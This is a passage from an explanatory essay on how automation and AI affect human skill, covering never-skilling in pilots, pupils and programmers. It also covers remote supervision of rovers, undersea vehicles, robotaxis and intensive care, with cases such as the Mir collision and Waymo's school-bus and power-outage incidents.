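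This result will not hold everywhere. Where AI is much better than any doctor, working unaided puts patients at greater risk and preserves a skill that doctors should seldom use. The case for a quota then depends on whether the work can wait when the system is down. Most colonoscopies can wait a few days, so a clinic could postpone them. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation which can safely delay its work may need no reserve of skill. A hospital can't postpone the brain scan of a patient who is having a stroke, so it needs someone who can read one unaided.

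A quota would also be a poor way to detect a decline in colonoscopy skill. Only about a quarter of examinations find an adenoma, so a doctor's detection rate varies a lot by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent in a single doctor's rate, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before the fall and another 820 after it. The hospital could learn almost nothing about any one doctor from a few dozen cases a year, although it could pool the results of many doctors.

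Doctors who read images have an easier way to practise. A hospital can give them a set of old scans with known answers, including far more disease than they would see in a normal week, and no patient is harmed if they miss something. The British screening programme for diabetic eye disease already regularly tests the people who grade its photographs. Reading real scans before seeing the AI's marks also keeps radiologists in practice. Colonoscopy is harder to practise this way because finding a polyp depends on where the doctor points the camera, and a recording shows only where someone else pointed it.

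## Never acquiring the skill

Never-skilling affects people who have yet to learn a skill. Natali and colleagues call it "upskilling inhibition" and include advanced skills that a qualified person never develops. It may be more awkward for employers than deskilling, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, because it affects junior staff, whom companies are already hiring in smaller numbers.

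Studies of experienced pilots provide little evidence about whether people who train with automation ever acquire the skill. The Boeing 747 pilots in Casner's simulator had all learned to fly by hand, so the experiment could suggest how much of that skill they had kept, but not whether they would have learned it if they had used an autopilot from the first lesson. Someone who has lost a skill can also usually relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it, and may notice that the work feels harder than it used to, a comparison a beginner can't make.

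Never-skilling is in one way easier to study than the loss of an expert's skills, which may take years to fade. Researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without a machine and then test everyone without it, sometimes on the same day.

### Children of the magenta line

On a modern cockpit display, a magenta line marks the programmed route. Ong and colleagues use the phrase "children of the magenta line" for younger pilots who came to depend on the autopilot and lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand.

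The phrase originally had little to do with beginners. Warren Vanderburgh, a pilot at American Airlines, used it to title a class in Dallas in April 1997, according to Air Facts' *Stepping down in automation* (2020). The airline had asked him to deal with accidents, incidents and rule violations that seemed to come from dependence on automation. His group attributed 68 percent of the events to mismanaged automation.

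The class was for working airline pilots, who Deener says were increasingly accustomed to following the line. A typical mistake was to keep typing into the flight management computer when there was no time, for example after a late change of runway. Vanderburgh taught pilots to step down a level of automation when things got complicated, from the computer to simple autopilot commands, or all the way to flying by hand. That advice only helps someone who can already fly by hand, so the class was about how trained pilots manage automation and is not evidence of never-skilling.

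Nearly all pilots learn to control an aircraft by hand because they train in light aircraft before airliners. A student learns to take off and land by hand, flies alone, and passes a flying test with an examiner before getting a licence. But light aircraft now have autopilots and moving maps too, and many flight schools use digital displays from the first lesson. As a result, navigation is probably the skill that students are most likely to miss. One instructor, commenting on the Air Facts article, reported often hearing students call paper maps obsolete and responding by switching off their GPS.

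Experiments have tested only part of this worry. A small trial on a computer-based flight trainer, reported in *Transitioning from Digital to Analog Instrumentation* (Whitehurst and Rantz, 2011), suggested that pilots perform worse when they move from digital displays to traditional dials. In *Digital Training to Analog Flying* (2011), Whitehurst and Rantz planned a further study of how many practice sessions pilots would need to regain their earlier standard.

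But a display does not fly the aircraft, and airlines had already struggled for two decades to retrain pilots moving from dials to screens, so the trial may show only that an unfamiliar cockpit is difficult. It did not compare students who learn hand flying first with those who learn the autopilot first. The usual order of training seems to be based more on experience and common sense than on experiments.

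### Learners in a driving simulator

An experiment with cars addresses the question more directly. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 60 people, mostly university students, practise in a driving simulator. Half drove laps of a race track, and half parked between two stationary vehicles. Everyone drove unaided before and after the practice. During practice, a third had full control, a third had standard assistance that blended their steering and braking with a computer's, and a third used a system designed to teach.

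The teaching system estimates how much a learner can gain from each situation:

learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

A situation where help makes no difference is either too easy or too hard to learn from. The system guides the learner towards situations where help makes a large difference, such as a fast, tight bend. It is also meant to help less there, so that learners can tell which results are their own doing.

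Standard assistance kept the racers safe but taught them little. Their lap times improved only about a fifth as much as those of people who used the teaching system. People who practised alone improved their lap times most, but they had about twice as many collisions while practising and learned less about driving smoothly. In parking, the teaching system had an advantage mainly when learners started from an angle they had not practised.

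Each group had only ten people, who practised for two laps or four parking attempts, and nobody came back weeks later for another test. Still, the experiment suggests that assistance can help people drive while making it harder for them to learn how. For now, the driving test gives learners some protection, since they generally have to control the car themselves to pass.

### Turkish pupils with GPT-4

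*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), describes the best-known school experiment. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes, from the ninth to the eleventh grade, took part at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They practised maths problems in four 90-minute sessions and later took an exam without AI on the same topics.

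Some classes practised without AI. Others used "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group used "GPT Tutor", which had guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Both programs ran on GPT-4. The table compares the marks of the two AI groups with those of pupils who had no AI.

| Group | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
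| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences. If a pupil without AI would have scored 60 on the exam, a 17 percent reduction would lower the mark to about 50.

The pupils with GPT Base learned less from the practice than their classmates did, rather than losing a skill they already had. Bastani and colleagues think this was because the pupils used the program as a crutch. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the harm but produced no benefit. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out that pupils who practised alone did just as well on the test as those with GPT Tutor. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought both programs were a great success.

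GPT-4 dates from early 2023, and current models are much better at maths. Better answers might help pupils who study them, but they would also make copying more rewarding, so it is hard to say whether a repeat of the trial would find more harm or less. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found that the model's version made no significant difference to learning, but it compared GPT-4 with the even older GPT-3.5.

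### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who are paid to do a task can also fail to learn from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although The Next Web describes them as mostly junior. So experienced people can also fail to acquire a skill if they use AI when they have to learn something new.

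The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz, 4.15 points out of 27 below the group without AI. That is a gap of 15 percentage points, although both the paper and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, give it as 17. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks either.

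Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
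| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last group took less than five minutes longer than the first and scored more than twice as well. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone curious enough to ask how the code works might well have scored highly anyway.

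Newer tools leave the user even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code much less well. When everyone then had to extend their code without the agent, those who had used it lost most of their lead. They still preferred the agent, although they admitted understanding less.

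### What the causal studies show together

In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated a review of generative AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers they had collected, only 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect, up from 20 in March. They conclude that students are more likely to learn when AI explains things or guides practice than when it does the work for them, and that neither use helps consistently. The table lists some of the trials they describe, including the most encouraging new ones.

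| Learners | What the trial compared | Result on a later test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,423 pupils in grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini in half of maths lessons for eight weeks, or ordinary lessons | 0.258 standard deviations higher with AI |
| 770 high-school students, Taiwan | An AI tutor with practice problems in an order adapted to the student, or in a fixed order | 0.15 standard deviations higher with the adapted order |
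| 211 US undergraduates | Generative AI or traditional sources for an unfamiliar technical topic | More knowledge with AI, both at once and a week later |
| 6,997 US pupils in grades 6–8 | A maths program with or without an AI tutor | No overall difference |
| 85 Brazilian undergraduates | ChatGPT or traditional study materials | Lower with ChatGPT, 45 days later |

A gain of 0.258 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, which is a lot for eight weeks. But the pupils in Sierra Leone also worked in pairs, towards goals set by their teachers, and discussed the work as a class, so some of the gain may have come from those activities. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. Google helped to run the trial. The Taiwanese trial can't show whether an AI tutor is better than none, because every student had one.

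The Brazilian students who used ChatGPT may have learned less because they studied less. They spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. If students generally stop early when they have AI, that is still a harm, but a different one from learning less per hour.

Researchers also disagree about how an AI tutor should behave. The Turkish trial suggests that it should hold back the answer. Yet in a newer trial with 199 US college students, those who got the answer and an explanation straight away scored higher than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. In another trial, with 97 US graduate students, making students attempt a task before they could use AI did not significantly improve learning.

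The largest study in the review, by Rismanchian and colleagues, is observational. It examined 3.2 million records from an online maths program used by US pupils and college students. Some of the program's problems are text that a student can easily paste into a chatbot, while others involve graphs that are harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to the graph problems. A student who would otherwise get 70 percent right would get about 64 percent. The researchers could not see who had used a chatbot, and FutureEd cautions that one study does not settle how much AI harms learning. But the pattern is what one would expect if students were skipping the practice.

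The longest follow-ups last only weeks, so nobody knows whether the gains or the losses persist. Usage data will not fill this gap because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, AI companies can observe how millions of people use their tools but not what those people can later do alone.

### Bans in New York and Los Angeles

Some school districts are acting before better evidence is available. In September 2026 the two largest in the US, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on students' use of generative AI, Education Week reported. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. Nobody has yet measured the effects of either.

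The research suggests that a ban would have both benefits and drawbacks. It could prevent the kind of unrestricted use in class that harmed the Turkish pupils, though not use at home, but it would also rule out lessons like the ones in Sierra Leone. New York's policy stops at the end of middle school, so researchers might learn about its effects by comparing changes in unaided test scores in the grades just below and just above that cutoff, although those grades also differ in other ways.

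### Medical students and junior doctors

There is much less evidence about trainee doctors. Natali and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on AI and the loss of medical skill, all of them interview studies, reviews, essays or opinion pieces. None tested what trainees could do after learning with AI.

We can't learn much about trainees from the colonoscopy research, because even the less experienced doctors in Norway had learned to do colonoscopies before they used AI. The mammogram experiment is more worrying, because the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled. A trainee who keeps following wrong suggestions might suffer from what Ong and colleagues call "mis-skilling", which usually means learning the machine's mistakes as if they were correct.

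Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals might keep AI out of trainees' clinical work until they have shown basic competence, and continue to check their skills afterwards. Pilots train in a similar order. The proposal is an opinion, and the evidence for it is indirect. The trial in which students had to attempt a task before using AI is weak evidence against it, because those students waited only a few minutes, whereas trainees would work unaided for months or years.

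Restricting AI would lead to more mistakes if it prevents some that junior doctors would otherwise make. Hospitals could avoid most of these by having trainees record their own diagnosis before they see the software's, with a senior doctor checking both. Trainees could also practise in simulators. Gan and Gan cite research from 2011 which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught some clinical skills better than traditional training. The proposal also leaves students free to study with AI. They could ask a chatbot to explain why a patient's potassium is high, which may help them learn, but they would lose practice if it diagnosed every patient on the ward.

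### How far the comparison with pilots holds

The argument from pilots to pupils is weak because aviation has never shown that automation stops beginners from learning. Pilots have mostly been taught to fly by hand first. The experiments with pupils and programmers are better evidence than anything from aviation.

A plausible explanation in both fields is that people learn by attempting a task, getting it wrong and working out why, and they miss this practice when a machine does the task for them. The debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fit this explanation, as do the lap times of the learners with standard assistance.

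The fields differ most in what the skill is for. A pilot's skill is a means to a safe flight. If a pilot never learns to navigate by radio beacon, no passenger suffers unless the flight computer fails. In a school, the skill is the purpose, so a chatbot that writes a pupil's essay flawlessly can do harm even though no machine has failed. Making the chatbot more reliable would not prevent that harm, whereas a more reliable autopilot makes a flight safer. Medicine falls in between, because a patient needs the right diagnosis, whoever makes it, but a teaching hospital also has to train doctors.

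Aviation guards against never-skilling mainly by requiring student pilots to fly for an examiner before they can get a licence. Trainee doctors in Britain also take a practical exam, in which they question and examine patients. A supervised school exam without AI could likewise catch a pupil who had relied on a chatbot all year.

But much school and university work is unsupervised. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) warns that AI can do typical introductory programming assignments at least as well as students, so a good mark no longer shows that a student can program. Balepur and colleagues found the same problem in their experiment, where novices with an agent produced code as accurate as the experts'. Asking people not to use AI isn't enough. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the programmers in the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings,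 about 25 percent still did.

Even supervised exams are weaker checks than a flying test. They often come after years of study, when it is late to discover that a pupil never learned to write. A pupil who fails may still move up with the class, while a student pilot has to train more and try again. An exam of two or three hours also cannot test some skills, such as planning a long research project. Schools could fix some of this with short, frequent tests that lead to extra teaching, which would be closer to how flight schools work.

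### Skills that may not be worth learning

Lacking a skill is not always a loss. Few people regret that they can't use a slide rule. One objection is that if AI will always be available to write code or essays, schools should stop teaching people to write them unaided and teach them to use AI well instead.

Software engineering is already moving in this direction. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers said that, with AI, they break problems into smaller parts less often and step through code with a debugger less often. The survey suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant, as well as writing it, although many people had expected engineers to need to read more. It doesn't show whether engineers should work this way, and most of today's engineers learned to read code before they could leave it to AI.

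The usual reply is that someone has to check the machine's work. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a crutch may never build the skills they need to use it effectively. Evidence from programming gives this some support. Among the students who used Balepur's agent, those who already knew more about web programming understood the resulting code better. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging, which is the skill a person needs when AI-written code goes wrong.

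This reply does not justify teaching everything schools now teach. Checking work can take less skill than producing it, and Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because a programmer can easily look up the exact wording of a command. Gan and Gan say that people can learn to check work through exercises designed for this, without doing the whole job by hand. The reply also gets weaker as AI improves and human corrections become less useful.

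A better reason to keep teaching basic skills such as reading, writing and arithmetic is that pupils use them to learn almost everything else, including how to judge what a chatbot tells them, and nobody can predict which skills a child of ten will later need. The case for teaching a narrow skill that an adult could learn in a few weeks if needed, such as the details of one programming library, is much weaker.

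## Supervising from a distance

The people who supervise a Mars rover, an undersea robot or a driverless taxi usually can't reach the machine, so they depend on the information sent over a communication link. They can divide the work with the machine in three main ways. In remote driving, a person watches live video and steers the machine continuously. In advance planning, people send a list of instructions, which the machine carries out alone before it reports back. In remote assistance, the machine does the job itself and contacts a person only when its software's confidence is low.

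### Delay and bandwidth

Remote driving suffers most from delay, because the driver has to see the effect of one correction before making the next. In the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied people at MIT who operated a mechanical hand through a delayed link. They stopped trying to control it continuously. Instead they made a small move, waited to see the result, and then made another. The cost of working this way is easy to estimate:

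total time ≈ time without delay + number of moves × round-trip delay

A delay of three seconds per move adds one minute to a task of 20 moves. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. With a 20-minute round trip, the same task would take nearly seven extra hours.

Engineers therefore plan a rover's work in advance, often a Martian day at a time. The rover sends back pictures and measurements, the team decides where it should go and what to examine, and planners write the commands and test them in simulation before sending them. The rover has to deal with any rocks it meets on the way. *Autonomous robotics is essential for Mars 2020 rover mission and beyond* (Verma et al., 2023) reports that Perseverance used its own navigation software for 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year. In December 2025, NASA's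 Jet Propulsion Laboratory had a generative AI model plan the routes for two drives, of 210 and 246 metres. Engineers checked the commands before sending them, so part of their job had changed from planning to checking.

Under the sea, bandwidth can matter more than delay. A pilot can drive a vehicle on a cable because its video arrives with no noticeable lag. A vehicle without a cable communicates with its ship by sound, which travels through water at only about 1,500 metres per second. If the vehicle is three kilometres away, a message and its reply take about four seconds. An operator could work with that delay by waiting for the result of each move before making the next. But at 1,000 bits per second, a plausible rate for an acoustic link, a small photograph of 100 kilobytes takes more than 13 minutes to arrive, which is too slow for steering around obstacles.

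| Machine | Round-trip delay | What the link can carry | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersea vehicle on a cable | Negligible | Live video | Remote driving |
| Undersea vehicle without a cable, 3 km away | About 4 seconds | A few numbers, sometimes a small picture | A plan, with occasional changes |
| Mars rover | 6 to 44 minutes | Pictures, in batches | A plan, often for a day |
| Waymo taxi | Roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | Live video | Remote assistance |

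A taxi's link is good enough for remote driving at low speed. During a 0.3-second delay, a car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres, but a car at 70 mph travels more than 9 metres, before counting the driver's reaction time. Mobile connections also drop out. A rover that loses contact can sit still until the next day, but a car cannot safely stop on a freeway.

### The collision with Mir

A short delay does not make remote driving safe if the driver lacks information. On June 25, 1997, the commander of the Russian space station Mir was steering an uncrewed cargo ship towards the station by remote control when the ship hit it. He was only a few kilometres from the ship, so the radio delay was negligible.

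The cargo ships, called Progress, normally docked automatically using a Ukrainian radar system, which Russia could no longer afford, according to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*. Mission control wanted to know whether a crew could do the whole approach with the manual backup. An operator on Mir would move two hand controllers while watching a picture from a camera on the cargo ship. *Collision in Space*, an analysis of the human factors in the accident, reports that crews had previously taken over only within the last 200 metres, but in March 1997 the commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, tried the manual approach from 8 kilometres. No picture appeared on his screen, and the ship missed the station by 30 to 200 metres, by the crew's guesses.

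Interference from the radar may have caused the missing picture, so mission control had the radar turned off for the second attempt. That also removed the crew's measurements of distance and speed. They had a hand-held laser rangefinder, but couldn't see the ship through a window when they needed to use it.

Tsibliyev took over at 6 kilometres, with the ship approaching at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5. He had to judge the speed from how quickly the station grew on his screen. At that distance, the image would grow by about 1.1 percent in ten seconds at the actual speed and 0.8 percent at the planned one. Hardly anyone could see that difference even on a good screen, and his was blurry, with clouds moving behind the station. He realised the ship was too fast only when it was about 250 metres away. He braked for the last minute, but the ship hit the station at about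 3 metres per second and punctured one of its modules. The crew had about 28 minutes before they would have had to abandon Mir, and they sealed off the module in 11.

Lack of practice may have contributed. Tsibliyev had last used the docking simulator four months earlier, and there was none on board. The pilots in the 1971 experiment lost cognitive skills over the same length of time. But Tsibliyev was considered one of the best operators of the system, and when other cosmonauts tried a similar approach in a simulator after the accident, some missed the docking port and some hit the station. The only one who braked successfully had partly ignored the instructions. Many of these simulations made the ship harder to control than it really was, so they don't show that the task was impossible. Still, more practice at the same task might not have been enough.

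Tsibliyev was also exhausted after two days of rest in four months, and his pay depended on completing the planned work. In *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR Flight Readiness Review*, Ryumin (1997), speaking for Energia, the company that ran Mir, mainly blamed the commander's errors and failure to follow procedures. Tsibliyev's last manoeuvres did make things worse, since later simulations found that the ship might have missed if he had done nothing. But he could not have known this without the ship's distance and speed, and mission control had planned a test in which he would not have them.

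The accident also knocked out the station's instruments and set it spinning. According to NASA, the American astronaut Michael Foale estimated the rate of spin by holding his thumb up to the stars at a window, and controllers in Moscow used his estimate to fire the engines and stop the spin. Remote supervisors often depend on somebody at the scene, but an empty taxi has nobody on board to ask.

### What robotaxi staff may do

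In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote staff to seven US companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Their replies describe broadly the same arrangement. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff for the company's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. If nobody answers a lorry's request, it is supposed to pull over safely by itself.

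When Waymo's software encounters something ambiguous, such as an odd road closure, it sends a question. Another program passes the question to an available agent who is qualified to answer that type. The agent looks at the scene and replies, and may suggest a path around an obstacle. The software then decides whether to use the advice, and the agent becomes available to other cars. An exchange usually lasts seconds, and the software resolves most of its questions before anyone answers.

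Markey's letter had compared these agents to aircraft dispatchers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejected the comparison in the company's reply because a dispatcher follows a flight from beginning to end, while a Waymo agent does not follow any car. He is right about the difference, so most of what aviation learned about long, uneventful monitoring does not apply to these agents.

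The companies differ most on whether staff may ever move a car. Five of the seven rule it out. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph to get off a fast road, but by February nobody had used it outside training. As a last resort, Tesla's staff may take direct control of a stationary or nearly stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph, so that it isn't stuck in a bad place until someone fetches it.

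Working conditions vary too. May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, but not an American one. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, notes that no federal standard covers any of this.

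The report gives delay a lot of attention. Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. Motional's is 300 milliseconds from the car to the agent and 80 in the other direction, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figure. The report cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second should make little difference to a car waiting several seconds for a person to read a question and answer it. Delay matters more for Tesla, whose staff sometimes drive the cars remotely.

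All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Waymo argued that a count of requests would mislead, because so many never need an answer, and that the figures are trade secrets. The first argument is reasonable, but Waymo could address it by publishing how many answers changed what a car did. Motional did reveal that about 90 percent of its requests in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent now. This shows that its software has improved at avoiding obstacles, but not whether it needs less help overall.

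### A school bus in Austin

Remote assistance can go wrong even when a car stops and requests help. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about one such incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car's software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent replied. There was no crash.

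The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. It seems likely that the agent had a licence, since the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's licensing exception is for staff abroad. An outdated picture is possible, but a normal delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the error, because several cars had already passed the bus while it was signalling.

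No one was supposed to be watching this car, so this was not the automation complacency that investigators found in Tempe. Its software detected that it might need help, which the two hands-free Fords failed to do. There is no sign of mode confusion or lost skill.

The incident fits two other findings better. First, people make poor decisions when they lack situation awareness. An agent who joins for a few seconds has to work out what is happening on the street without having seen the bus pull up or the children waiting. Second, a human check can reduce accuracy. The car had correctly stopped, and a person overruled it, like a clinician who rejects a correct diagnosis from an AI. The car then followed the person's wrong advice, which is the reverse of automation bias, where a person follows a machine's wrong advice.

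Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard probably works best when the car's sensors can detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the path that an agent has suggested. It is weaker when the advice is about what something means. If the software accepts an agent's mistaken answer that the bus is not signalling, nothing else keeps the car waiting. Waymo could require stronger evidence before a car moves than before it stays put, such as the same answer from two agents, because a needless start could kill a child, while a needless wait only delays the trip by a minute.

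Better agents would not have prevented all of Waymo's incidents with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a defect that made cars stop for a bus and then set off again while the bus was still signalling. The company had updated the software by mid-November 2025, two months before the agent's mistake. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a pupil was crossing. The number that involved a remote agent is unknown.

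### How many cars one person can help

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty and 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. An agent's workload depends on how many questions need an answer and how long each answer takes, but Waymo does not publish either figure. The ratio is a poor measure of workload because agents are not assigned their own cars, many cars are parked or charging at any given moment, and some of the 70 are specialists who deal with collisions and the police.

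Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit on the help its cars receive. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour. Seventy agents working without pause could provide 252,000 seconds of attention an hour, which is less than 11 seconds per mile. At an average of 15 mph, a mile takes four minutes, so each car could have an agent's attention for at most about 4 percent of its driving time. That is too little for people in distant offices to be secretly driving the cars, though the cars may still need help often. Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi service, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, with one agent for every 15 to 20 cars.

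The fleet has since grown by about half, and Waymo expects to need fewer agents per mile as its software improves, so the ratio from February may no longer hold.

Researchers who work on drones and other robots have a measure for this problem, called fan-out, which is the number of vehicles that one person can handle. In its simplest form:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can go unattended + time each interaction takes) ÷ time each interaction takes

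If a drone can fly for nine minutes without attention and then needs one minute of it, one person can in theory handle ten drones. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argued in *Predicting controller capacity in supervisory control of multiple UAVs* that this estimate is too optimistic because it leaves out the time drones spend waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, is still working out what is going on, or has not noticed that it needs anything. When the researchers added these waits to a simulation, the number of drones one person could handle fell by up to 67 percent. Even with highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions, it fell by 36 percent.

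Loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting. Robotaxi companies avoid some of it because their cars request help, so nobody has to notice the problem, but their agents still have to understand each new scene. Waiting also does more harm on a street, because a taxi that stops in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it, while a drone can often circle until its operator is free.

### When every car asks at once

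A simple fan-out calculation treats each vehicle's need for help as independent, so that when one needs help, most of the others don't. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requests an agent's confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also admits that the requests piled up and the slow replies added to the congestion.

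Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of them because of ordinary traffic. More than 96 percent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

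People had to move more than 60 of the Waymo robotaxis that stalled during a December power outage in San Francisco, and a city supervisor described fire engines and buses stuck behind them (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

Requests for help can quickly form a queue. Suppose that 800 cars each need one answer an hour and that each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. Seven agents could just about keep up. If traffic signals go dark and every car then asks once every three minutes, more than 130 agents are needed, nearly twice as many as Waymo had on duty for its whole fleet. A company is unlikely to keep that many on duty for a rare emergency.

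Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, who led the drone study, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should control how companies use remote assistance. Better management would have helped, since Waymo took most of an hour to suspend the service after the backlog began. But the software's confirmation requests were also part of the problem. Waymo had introduced them as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

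Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also tell the whole fleet that an area has lost power, so cars there no longer need to send requests. This fixes the queue by removing the human check when the streets are unusually confusing, but it is probably still the right choice, given how many dark signals the cars had already crossed safely. Another option, which Zoox described to Markey, is to reduce the number of cars in service if its agents are getting too busy.

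More agents would not solve every jam. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, noted that some stalled taxis were blocking other taxis. Somebody then has to decide which car moves first, which is hard if agents handle each car separately. Another danger is a fault that hits many cars at once. On March 31, 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, China, and some passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). A queue for remote assistance is unlikely to stop a hundred cars simultaneously, so the cause was more likely something the cars shared.

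### Doctors at a distance

Surgeons have shown that remote control can work in medicine. In 2001 a team in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, over a dedicated fibre-optic line with an average delay of 155 milliseconds. Marescaux and colleagues (2001), in *Transatlantic robot-assisted telesurgery*, estimated that surgeons could work safely with a delay of up to about 330 milliseconds. Other surgeons stood beside the patient in case the connection failed, so operating remotely did not reduce the number of staff needed.

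Tele-intensive care is much more common. Specialists in a central office follow the monitors and records of patients in many hospitals and advise the doctors and nurses at the bedside. Unlike Waymo's agents, they often watch continuously and can raise problems nobody has asked about, which makes their work more like air traffic control.

The evidence that remote monitoring helps intensive care patients is mixed. *Association of Telemedicine for Remote Monitoring of Intensive Care Patients With Mortality, Complications, and Length of Stay* (Thomas and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 4,000 patients in six American units before and after remote monitoring began, and found no overall improvement in deaths or length of stay. The local doctors had given the remote team full authority over treatment for only 31 percent of patients. For the others, it could act only in a life-threatening emergency.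 Lilly and colleagues (2011) reported better results from another American hospital, where deaths fell from 13.6 to 11.8 percent. That hospital had also reorganised how its staff followed good practice, so remote monitoring may not explain the whole improvement.

*Effect of Tele-ICU on Clinical Outcomes of Critically Ill Patients* (Pereira et al., 2024) reports a later randomised trial of a more limited form of the idea, with about 17,000 patients in 30 Brazilian intensive care units. In half of the units, a specialist joined the staff's daily rounds by video. Patients in those units left intensive care no sooner than patients in the others, and died at about the same rate. The trial did not test round-the-clock monitoring, and the specialists could only advise. A better connection to the adviser will not help a bedside team that lacks the time, staff or equipment to follow the advice.

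## Training, incident reporting and blame

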